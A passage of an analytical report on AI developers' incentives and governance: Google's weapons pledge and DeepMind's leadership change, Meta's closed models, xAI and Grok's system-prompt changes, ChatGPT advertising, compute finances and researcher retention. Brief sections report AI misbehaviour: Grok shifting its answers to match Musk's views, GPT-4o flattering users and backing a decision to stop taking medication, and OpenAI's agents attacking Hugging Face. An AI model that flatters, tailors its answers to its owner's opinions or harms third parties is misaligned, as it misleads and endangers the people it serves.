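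Turner adds that Google can't do the weighing when a customer may use Gemini for any lawful purpose on classified networks, because Google doesn't learn what the purposes are. He also argues that someone who wants democracies to have military AI could still support a contract that lists permitted and forbidden uses. For instance, Google could have sold the Pentagon the use of Gemini for missile defence without allowing every other lawful use.

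Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) states that the AI Principles continue to guide its work. That may well be true of the current principles, but a company that writes its own rules can change them and then truthfully report that it complies.

### From open research to Gemini

DeepMind built its reputation on published research, such as its work on AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Publication was one of the clearest ways its work benefited people outside Google. In 2019 Hodson found that researchers were already complaining about layers of internal approval. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

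According to the report, studies exposing weaknesses in Google's products also became harder to publish. This is more worrying than holding papers back for six months, which does limited damage to science. A paper on how to trick Gemini into helping with a crime could embarrass Google, but customers and other developers would need to know about the problem. The report said the restrictions were meant to stop competitors from benefiting, though some secrecy might also make the world safer by keeping dangerous techniques from spreading. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

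DeepMind's work has also moved towards products, though it has not abandoned science. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers credited on the AlphaFold paper over the previous year. Some moved to Gemini, but others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, all of which fit the original mission fairly well.

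### The change of leadership in August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

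Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to help get the next steps right. Kavukcuoglu wrote in a memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), that the mission to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity "does not change". He added that his main focus was the Gemini roadmap and that DeepMind must work with "absolute intention and velocity".

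*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers saw the change as another loss of independence, and one called it a small step in a continuing trend. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The practical change may be smaller than it looks. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had already handed over daily operations about a year earlier and that nobody forced him out.

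Still, the change removes a possible obstacle to releasing a model that DeepMind's leaders think is dangerous. Previously, Pichai would have had to overrule Hassabis, a Nobel laureate with a large personal following who could have resigned as chief executive in protest. Now he would be overruling a senior vice president who reports to him. Hassabis can still object as chairman, but Google has not said that the chairman can block any decision.

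Dean left on the same day to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that will automate scientific research. He told the New York Times that outside a public company his team could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Dean has a reason to speak well of his new company, and he wasn't breaking with Google, since Alphabet is investing in Discovery Loop and supplying its computers. But after 27 years at Google, he knows as well as almost anyone how much freedom it allows its researchers.

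### Meta and open models

Meta never accepted conditions like DeepMind's. For several years it was best known in AI for publishing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its Llama models, so that anyone could download, run and modify them. In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and would be safer because many people could examine them. He also wanted to keep Meta from depending on a rival's closed system the way it had depended on Apple's phones.

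Zuckerberg acknowledged in the letter that giving the models away didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to them wasn't its business. It also put pressure on companies such as OpenAI, which were selling access to similar models. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, which kept the models from Meta's largest competitors. Openness was useful to many researchers and small companies, but it was weak evidence of public spirit because it cost Meta so little.

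A year later, in his *Personal Superintelligence* letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he said that Meta's thinking hadn't particularly changed and that it had never published everything. He gave two more reasons for holding back: some models were becoming too large for most people to run, and publishing them might mainly help competitors.

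In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights. The public could use the model in Meta's own products, and selected partners could try it through a private API. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

It would be unfair to call this a broken promise, because in April 2024, three months before the open source letter, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing models if a change in their abilities made that irresponsible. Either safety or competition could explain why Meta closed Muse Spark, so the release doesn't show which mattered more. A better test will come once other developers have published equally capable models, because keeping Muse Spark closed would then protect almost nobody from misuse but might still protect Meta's business.

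Whatever the reason, Zuckerberg could make the change without anyone's approval. Companies and researchers who had built on Llama expecting open successors could keep using the old models but could not make Meta release new ones.

### xAI's legal status and its merger with SpaceX

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company and made it a benefit corporation the following month. Its legal purpose was to have "a material positive impact" on society and the environment, which is close to the standard wording of Nevada's statute and doesn't mention truth, AI or understanding the universe. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* notes that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's performance every year, and required xAI to publish a report.

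xAI gave up the status after about thirteen months, just over one annual reporting cycle. The Future of Life Institute dates its mistaken claims in court from November 2024, when it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A lawyer may simply have got it wrong. Even so, the status can't have mattered much inside xAI if the people presenting its case failed to notice that it was gone.

In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social media platform. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company with its own shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk, who controlled both companies, said one reason for the deal was that SpaceX could launch data centres into orbit, where solar power is plentiful.

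If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider its public purpose before agreeing to the sale. They would probably have agreed anyway, because Musk controlled enough votes and they could have argued that cheap computing power served that purpose. The larger effect of the sale is that xAI now shares a budget with rockets and satellites. SpaceX's mission is to make life multiplanetary, so a decision that is good for SpaceX as a whole may have little to do with whether Grok's answers are true.

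### Grok and the aim of seeking truth

Musk has said he wants an AI that seeks the truth even when the truth is unpopular. Several changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, show how xAI has pursued this.

In February 2025 users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and xAI removed it. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and began publishing its prompts. In July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions that had been live for 16 hours.

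These were failures of control more than of sincerity, because xAI reversed each of them. A more revealing case came the same month, when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation and it answered that misinformation was fuelling polarisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times found that an updated Grok named low fertility rates the next day, one of Musk's long-standing concerns.

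The question has no factual answer, so the new reply was no less true than the old one, but Grok changed its answer because its owner disagreed, without any new evidence. The programmer Simon Willison found a related problem in Grok 4, which searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had worked out that it belonged to xAI and tried to match the company's views. The company changed the prompt to discourage this.

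In Musk's defence, every developer shapes its models' answers, and he thinks rival models and older versions of Grok absorbed a left-wing bias from their training data. xAI also published its prompts, which made some of its changes easier to see than those of other developers. To show that the changes make Grok more truthful, xAI could test each version on questions with known answers, including some whose answers Musk would dislike.

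### What a rich parent can pay for

DeepMind's history is also the best argument for belonging to a large company. Smith wrote for the technology site Sifted that DeepMind operated largely independently for years, with Google's money and hardware and the freedom to study robotics, safety and protein folding. AlphaFold came out of that period. In 2017, DeepMind earned only £54 million from billing other Alphabet companies, about a quarter of what it spent on staff. An independent company with those accounts would have had to find new investors constantly, and OpenAI's search for capital led it to remove its profit cap.

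A rich parent company also makes it easier for an AI developer to be cautious. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the applications. Google could therefore delay a dangerous model for a year and survive comfortably. Such a delay would be weaker evidence of sincerity than the same delay by Anthropic, because Google would have less to lose, but it would protect the public just as well. So far Google has mostly used its resources to catch up. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates in 2026, but the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed neglect of its coding abilities, not safety concerns.

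Google's generosity toward DeepMind also depended on AI being a side project. When ChatGPT appeared to threaten Google's search business in late 2022, Google declared a "code red", and DeepMind's relative freedom ended soon afterwards. DeepMind researchers no longer have reliable access to hardware either. The Decoder cites a CNBC report that many of them are frustrated by limited access to Google's chips while Google Cloud sells the same chips to Anthropic.

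### Promising less

Developers that promise less are harder to accuse of hypocrisy. Meta's plan to give everybody a personal assistant exposes it to little such criticism, whereas Google was criticised in 2025 for going back on a written pledge. Ranking developers by their broken promises therefore favours those that never made any. It is fairer to compare what they do. Google and xAI both agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use their models for classified work, and Google's earlier pledge did not make its deal any worse.

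But Google's old pledge was useful. For seven years employees could quote it when they objected to a contract, and when Google deleted it, everyone could see what had changed. On his last day at DeepMind, Turner used the 2018 wording to challenge Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed, and many colleagues said they were disappointed too.

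## Advertising in ChatGPT and the promise of no advertising in Claude

Within three weeks of each other in early 2026, OpenAI publicly promised that ads in ChatGPT would never influence its answers, and Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude altogether. Each company set its own rules and can change them, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. How long the rules last will probably depend on how much money the company could make by relaxing them.

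### How OpenAI came to sell ads

Tangermann reports in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman dismissed advertising in ChatGPT as a "last resort" in 2024. By mid-2025 he had stopped ruling it out, though he said that changing ChatGPT's answers to suit whoever paid most would destroy users' trust. OpenAI announced its advertising plans on January 16, 2026. Altman's reasons, according to Storyboard18, were that AI systems are very expensive to run and that many people want to use them without paying.

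OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles:

- Advertising must support the mission by making AI accessible to more people.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate.
- Advertisers can't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- Users can switch off personalised ads and delete the data behind them, and they will always have some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
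- OpenAI does not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, and it puts their trust ahead of revenue.

The ads were for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. However, it described both limits as conditions of the test and did not include them in the five principles.

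Outsiders can check some of these promises. For instance, a researcher could ask ChatGPT the same questions from free and paid accounts and see whether the free answers favour advertisers' products. But only OpenAI can see whether its engineers are trying to keep people talking longer.

The test began in the United States on February 9. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that in October the ads were in 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. In December the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the annual rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes'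 *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)).

The lower figure is the better guide, because advertisers spend heavily before Christmas. It is about 6% of the $35 billion OpenAI expects to take in in 2026, or roughly $2 a year for each weekly user. Meta earns $2 billion from advertising in about three days. OpenAI doesn't depend on advertisers yet, but it could earn much more by selling ads more aggressively.

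OpenAI has already changed how it chooses ads. In January it described matching them to the current conversation. By the start of the test, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it was also using past chats and past interactions with ads, and putting the most relevant advertiser first. In October, Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) described a language model that infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs an auction for the ad space. Auctions usually take account of how much each advertiser will pay. None of this breaks the five principles, which leave OpenAI plenty of room to expand its advertising.

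### Zoë Hitzig's objections

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned on the day the test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarises. She doesn't consider advertising wrong in itself and accepts that OpenAI needs revenue.

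Hitzig objects to ads in ChatGPT because people have told it about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* quotes her calling the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". Advertisers don't need to read the archive to benefit from it. If OpenAI's system can infer that someone is lonely, it can show them an ad when they are most likely to buy.

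Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent for how such promises erode. In its early years, Facebook told users they would control their data and let them vote on changes to its policies. The US Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving users about privacy in 2011, and Facebook ended the votes in 2012. Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but thought later ones might not, because a growing ad business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* treats this distrust as her main point.

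Ten months later the principles still stand, which is slightly reassuring. But Hitzig predicted that they would change gradually as advertising revenue grew, and ads still bring in only a small share of OpenAI's revenue. A better test will come when OpenAI misses a revenue target and could meet it by, for example, allowing ads next to conversations about health.

OpenAI's best reply is that someone who can't afford a subscription is better off with an ad-supported ChatGPT than with none. Hitzig takes this argument seriously and wants a way to fund free access without manipulating users. She suggested that businesses that profit from AI could subsidise everyone else, or that an independent body could have binding control over how OpenAI uses conversations. OpenAI has adopted neither idea, though the second would barely restrict it if it intends to keep its principles.

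### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic announced on February 4 that "Claude will remain ad-free". Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains that this means no sponsored links beside a conversation, no answers influenced by advertisers and no product placements the user didn't ask for.

Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits or the bedroom, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Even ads kept separate from the answers would reward Anthropic for holding people's attention, though the most useful conversation might be short. The company also says it doesn't fully understand how the goals it sets for models shape their behaviour, so an advertising goal might have unintended effects. It argues, much as Hitzig does, that advertising tends to spread once managers build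 it into their revenue targets.

Anthropic's promise isn't very binding. The company says only that it will be "transparent about our reasons" if it needs to revisit the promise. The public purpose in its certificate of incorporation doesn't mention advertising, and users have no say. Consumer protection law would probably punish Anthropic for showing hidden ads while promising none, just as it would punish OpenAI for secretly selling data, but either company can change its policy by announcing a new one.

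The wording of the promise also leaves a gap, because Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users who ask it to, and hasn't ruled out taking a commission. If Anthropic earned 5% on every mattress bought through Claude, the conversation about sleep would involve the same conflict of interest, even without ads.

Keeping the promise costs Anthropic little at present because it sells mainly to businesses, which wouldn't want ads in their working tools. OpenAI also keeps ads out of its business plans. If Claude had 100 million free users and earned $2 a year from ads for each, roughly what OpenAI earns, the resulting $200 million would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its current rate.

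Anthropic also used the promise to attract customers. It bought Super Bowl commercials in which chatbots interrupted personal advice with sales pitches, a practice OpenAI's principles forbid. Altman called the campaign "dishonest" and said Anthropic made an expensive product for rich people. He added that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people in the United States use Claude (AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy*). His point about access is fair, since a company with fewer free users to support can more easily do without advertising. A purely commercial company in Anthropic's position would probably have made the same promise, so the promise is weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, although people who use Claude still benefit from it.

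### From income to behaviour

A developer's income can shape its models without anybody deciding to manipulate users. Managers set a target, such as revenue or the number of people who come back each week. Product teams test two versions of a model on different groups of users and keep the one that does better on the target. After many rounds, the model behaves in ways that earn money, including some that nobody asked for.

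| Source of income | The developer earns more when | Possible harm to users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | People spend more time with the model and reveal what they might buy | Needlessly long conversations, steering towards purchases |
| Flat subscriptions | Subscribers renew | Flattery, emotional dependence |
| Usage fees | Customers run more work through the model | Wasteful use, hasty automation of jobs |

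One advantage of flat subscriptions is that they give the developer no reason to prolong a conversation with someone who will renew anyway. Each extra message uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue.

Many businesses instead pay usage fees, so the developer earns more when they use more. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reported that one company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. A developer has little immediate reason to prevent such accidents, but it has a longer-term one, because customers who feel cheated cut back. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% said AI had saved them less than 10% of their costs. But usage fees also reward a developer for replacing employees, who aren't its customers, with AI agents.

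A chatbot can become too eager to please even without ads, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, when it had none. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising absurd business ideas and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained in early May what had gone wrong. It had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it.

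OpenAI may have used user ratings because they are an easy and sensible way to find out whether an answer helped, so the episode doesn't prove that it wanted to sell more subscriptions. But any developer that trains on approval runs the same risk of flattery, and Anthropic also needs satisfied users. Ads give a company another reason to leave some of the flattery in. OpenAI deserves credit for reversing quickly, although it had been publicly embarrassed and flattering answers had become bad for business.

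### Revenue and computing bills

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made the accounts public and the Financial Times verified them. The Next Web reported the latest quarterly figures in November 2026. More recent information on Anthropic is in its S-1 and in a Bloomberg report cited by Mowshowitz.

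| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $1.8 billion |
| Computing obligations | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $417 billion to roughly $800 billion |

The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so their revenue figures aren't quite comparable. Mowshowitz explains that the $80 billion loss headlines reported for Anthropic came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose, and that the business itself brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

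Estimates of Anthropic's obligations vary widely because analysts include different things. Hoffman and colleagues put its future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $441 billion of commitments, and Mowshowitz's total is nearly twice Tully's. Most of this money isn't due yet. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) found that by June 30 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, some of them for electricity over 20 years.

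Anthropic can pay its computing bills for now. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculates that computing and infrastructure cost it twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% a year later, because revenue grew faster than the capacity it had ordered in advance. If growth stops, the same contracts will hurt it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it uses it, while its customers can leave at any time.

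Fixed payments also make it more expensive to delay a model. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month and need $600 million of computing power to serve its customers. A developer that rents computers only as it needs them loses $400 million in profit for each month of delay, since it saves the $600 million. A developer with fixed contracts pays the $600 million anyway and loses the full $1 billion. The same holds whether the developer sells ads, subscriptions or usage. It can offset some of this loss by using the computers for other work, such as serving older models or running safety experiments.

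On November 30, less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

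In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2 billion on computing every six weeks. The direct cost of the six-week delay is probably much lower, because the postponed training would have used only part of that computing and the machines can do other work. Anthropic could lose more if the model reaches customers six weeks late and some have already switched to a rival. These potential losses make the delay better evidence of sincerity than the promise about ads. But Anthropic could easily afford the delay so soon after its record listing, while OpenAI, which is losing more than $10 billion a quarter, would find it much harder to afford.

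Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The promise to keep ads out of Claude hardly supports this claim, though Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms does.

### Investors who sell the computers

Some of the companies that collect these payments also own parts of the developers. Amazon and Google, for example, own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Microsoft received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than OpenAI took in from all its customers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn promised to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's chips.

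An investor that is also a supplier gets part of its money back through sales. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia chips, and those chips cost $3 billion to make, Nvidia has bought $10 billion of shares for $3 billion. Such investors can therefore finance a developer more generously than a pension fund would. But if the developer slows down, they lose sales as well as share value.

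Google's interests are more mixed, because it also sells Gemini. If Anthropic paused, Google would lose revenue from a large customer, but some of Claude's users would switch to Gemini. It is hard to predict whether Google would press Anthropic to hurry or be content to let it wait.

Anthropic rents computing power from Musk, who owns a competing developer. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to the Colossus data centres until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice (Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*). The short notice limits what Anthropic would owe if it needed less capacity, but it also lets Musk take away a large part of Anthropic's computing power within three months, though SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in revenue.

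### Whether customers pay for safety

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, the conflict between mission and revenue is much smaller than critics think.

Business customers want reliable models. The research firm Futurum Group surveyed 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026. Its *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that 55% named reliability and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) as a top obstacle to adopting AI, and 53% named privacy and security. Anthropic's commercial success is consistent with this demand for reliability, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to an early focus on business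 customers, which any developer could have chosen for purely commercial reasons.

Customers will pay to avoid harm that affects them. A bank loses money if a model invents a figure in a report, leaks account details or deletes a database, so it will pay more for a model that does these things less often. Research on making models follow instructions faithfully helps reduce these failures, and some of it also makes dangerous behaviour less likely.

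Other risks fall mostly on people who have no contract with the developer. For example, a terrorist who is a customer could get help with a biological weapon and use it on people who aren't customers. The attack by OpenAI's agents also harmed another company, Hugging Face.

Suppose a safeguard eliminates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth $1 billion a year to the world. A bank that would bear a ten-thousandth of the damage should be willing to pay only $100,000 a year for it, and would prefer that other customers paid. The bank also gains little by choosing a careful developer if a terrorist can use a careless one. Customers will therefore pay for far less of this kind of safety than the world needs, even if they all understand the danger.

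The two kinds of safety can also conflict. Customers want zero data retention for privacy, but it makes misuse harder to catch. Mowshowitz mentions data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the difficulties that preceded the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. Retaining data may protect the public, but it seems to have reduced Anthropic's sales because customers wanted privacy.

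Amodei's better argument is about recruitment. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell that to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Researchers can care about disasters that wouldn't affect their employer's profits, so they may choose an employer for precautions that customers ignore. This incentive applies only to practices that researchers know about and value more than the pay and computing power they could get elsewhere.

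Amodei doesn't expect the market to solve the problem alone. He warns that commercial incentives can also feed a "race to the bottom", and in his November essay he proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the pace of development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives but points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A law that applied to every developer would at least reduce the commercial disadvantage of caution, because customers couldn't escape a delay by switching to a rival under the same rules.

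## Researchers moving between developers

Amodei's argument about recruitment assumes that researchers care enough about an employer's precautions to choose a job because of them. Researchers also know more than outsiders about how developers behave, so their job moves are worth examining. Since at least 2023 many have been moving to Anthropic. They have also had financial reasons to move, which the available data can only partly separate from the appeal of the company's mission.

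### SignalFire's retention figures

The most widely quoted numbers come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, which looked at people who had joined a developer at least two years earlier and counted how many were still there at the end of their second year. Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

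SignalFire used public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may forget to update. It left out xAI because the company was too young. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI laboratory separately, so the Meta figure covers the whole company and is weak evidence about AI researchers. The DeepMind figure may be too high, because researchers waiting to join a rival may still list DeepMind as their employer. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that DeepMind was making some researchers wait six to 12 months on full pay before they could make such a move.

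Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in staff retention is two percentage points, which is too small to mean much. Its 13-point lead over OpenAI is more interesting, but the Anthropic employees in question joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The company was then small and had barely begun to sell anything, and people who took that risk probably cared more about safety than the average recruit of 2026. SignalFire (2026) gave no new retention figures for the developers but found that their mix of staff increasingly resembles that of large technology companies.

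The flow ratios depend partly on company size. Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 engineers, Anthropic has 250, and 2% of each group moves to the other company every year. Twenty people would go to Anthropic and five to OpenAI, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though neither company is more attractive. SignalFire itself attributes some of the imbalance to Anthropic being "the hot new startup" and DeepMind having a larger, longer-serving staff.

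SignalFire manages about $3 billion and invests in young companies that apply AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *SignalFire secures $1B to expand early-stage AI-focused investments* (2025). The notable investments the article lists, such as Grammarly, include no AI developer, and SignalFire was not among the six firms that GIC (2026) names as leaders of Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, though it could still own a smaller stake. It is also friendly with Anthropic. Two months after its report, it published *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), written with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting. This is a reason to be more careful with the firm's explanations, which credit Anthropic's culture, than with its counts.

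### Zeki's study of 20,900 people

In August 2026, Zeki Data, a British company, finished a more detailed study, which Nolan reported. It covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies and leaves out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people hired divided by the number who leave over the same period.

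| Company | SignalFire: two-year retention | OODA Loop: engineers hired per leaver, 2025 | Nolan: Zeki's arrivals-to-departures ratio | Nolan: Zeki's yearly growth since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 | 3 (2025) | Not reported |

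DeepMind's ratio has fallen a long way from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

The third column of the table comes from a second SignalFire study, published in August 2025, which also counted arrivals and departures. Its ratio for Anthropic is about an eighth of Zeki's. The studies cover different months, and SignalFire's also includes ordinary software and infrastructure engineers, but a gap that wide suggests that at least one of them measures departures badly. Departures are easy to miss. If a company hires 1,100 people and Zeki finds 50 who left, the ratio is 22, but if another 50 left without updating their profiles, the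 true ratio is 11. The ranking is more reliable than the ratios, because both studies put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

DeepMind's latest ratio is also uncertain because Zeki compiled the data in August, when the third quarter was only about half over and Jeff Dean and several colleagues had just left. Zeki also reported that DeepMind was losing ground in language models, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in language and multimodal models but only 15.6% of joiners did. But with two joiners for every leaver, DeepMind would gain about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Its language model staff may therefore have grown in number while shrinking as a share of all staff.

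Zeki Data (2025) also has a commercial interest in people believing that staff movements matter, because it advertises its data as a way to predict which technology companies will innovate.

### How many people leave

A high arrivals-to-departures ratio can mean that few people leave or that the company is hiring very fast. Zeki's growth figures help to separate the two. Call the number of staff at the start of the year *N*, arrivals *A* and departures *D*. If the company grows by a fraction *g* over the year, then *A* − *D* = *gN*. The ratio *r* is *A*/*D*, so *A* = *rD*. Substituting this into the first equation gives (*r* − 1)*D* = *gN*, and therefore:

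> departures as a share of opening headcount = *g* / (*r* − 1)

The share of the starting research staff who leave over the year is 1.52/21, or about 7%, for Anthropic and 0.97/4.7, or about 21%, for OpenAI. At these rates, an Anthropic research staff of 1,000 would lose 72 people over the year. An OpenAI staff of the same size would lose 206, hire 1,176 and end with 1,970.

Growth explains much of Anthropic's ratio of 22. If DeepMind lost 7% of its staff a year, as Anthropic does, but grew by only 27%, its ratio would be less than 5. Comparing only the ratios makes a large, slowly growing company look much worse at keeping people than it is.

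These results are rough because Zeki's growth rates are averages since 2022, while its ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI are for 2025. If OpenAI's growth had slowed to 60% by 2025, its yearly departures would be 13%, and if Anthropic's had risen to 200%, its departures would be nearly 10%. The mismatch in dates can change the result greatly, as with DeepMind, whose growth rate of 27% implies yearly departures of 2.5% with its 2023 ratio and 27% with its 2026 ratio.

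SignalFire's retention figures offer a partial check. If people leave at a steady rate, keeping 80% of recruits for two years, as Anthropic does, means losing about 11% a year, and keeping 67%, as OpenAI does, means losing about 18%. Those rates are fairly close to 7% and 21%. SignalFire's hiring ratios fit much less well. Combined with Zeki's growth rates, they imply that Anthropic loses 90% of its opening headcount every year, which can't be right. Anthropic probably does keep its researchers better than OpenAI does, but nobody has measured the difference well.

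### Meta's offers in 2025

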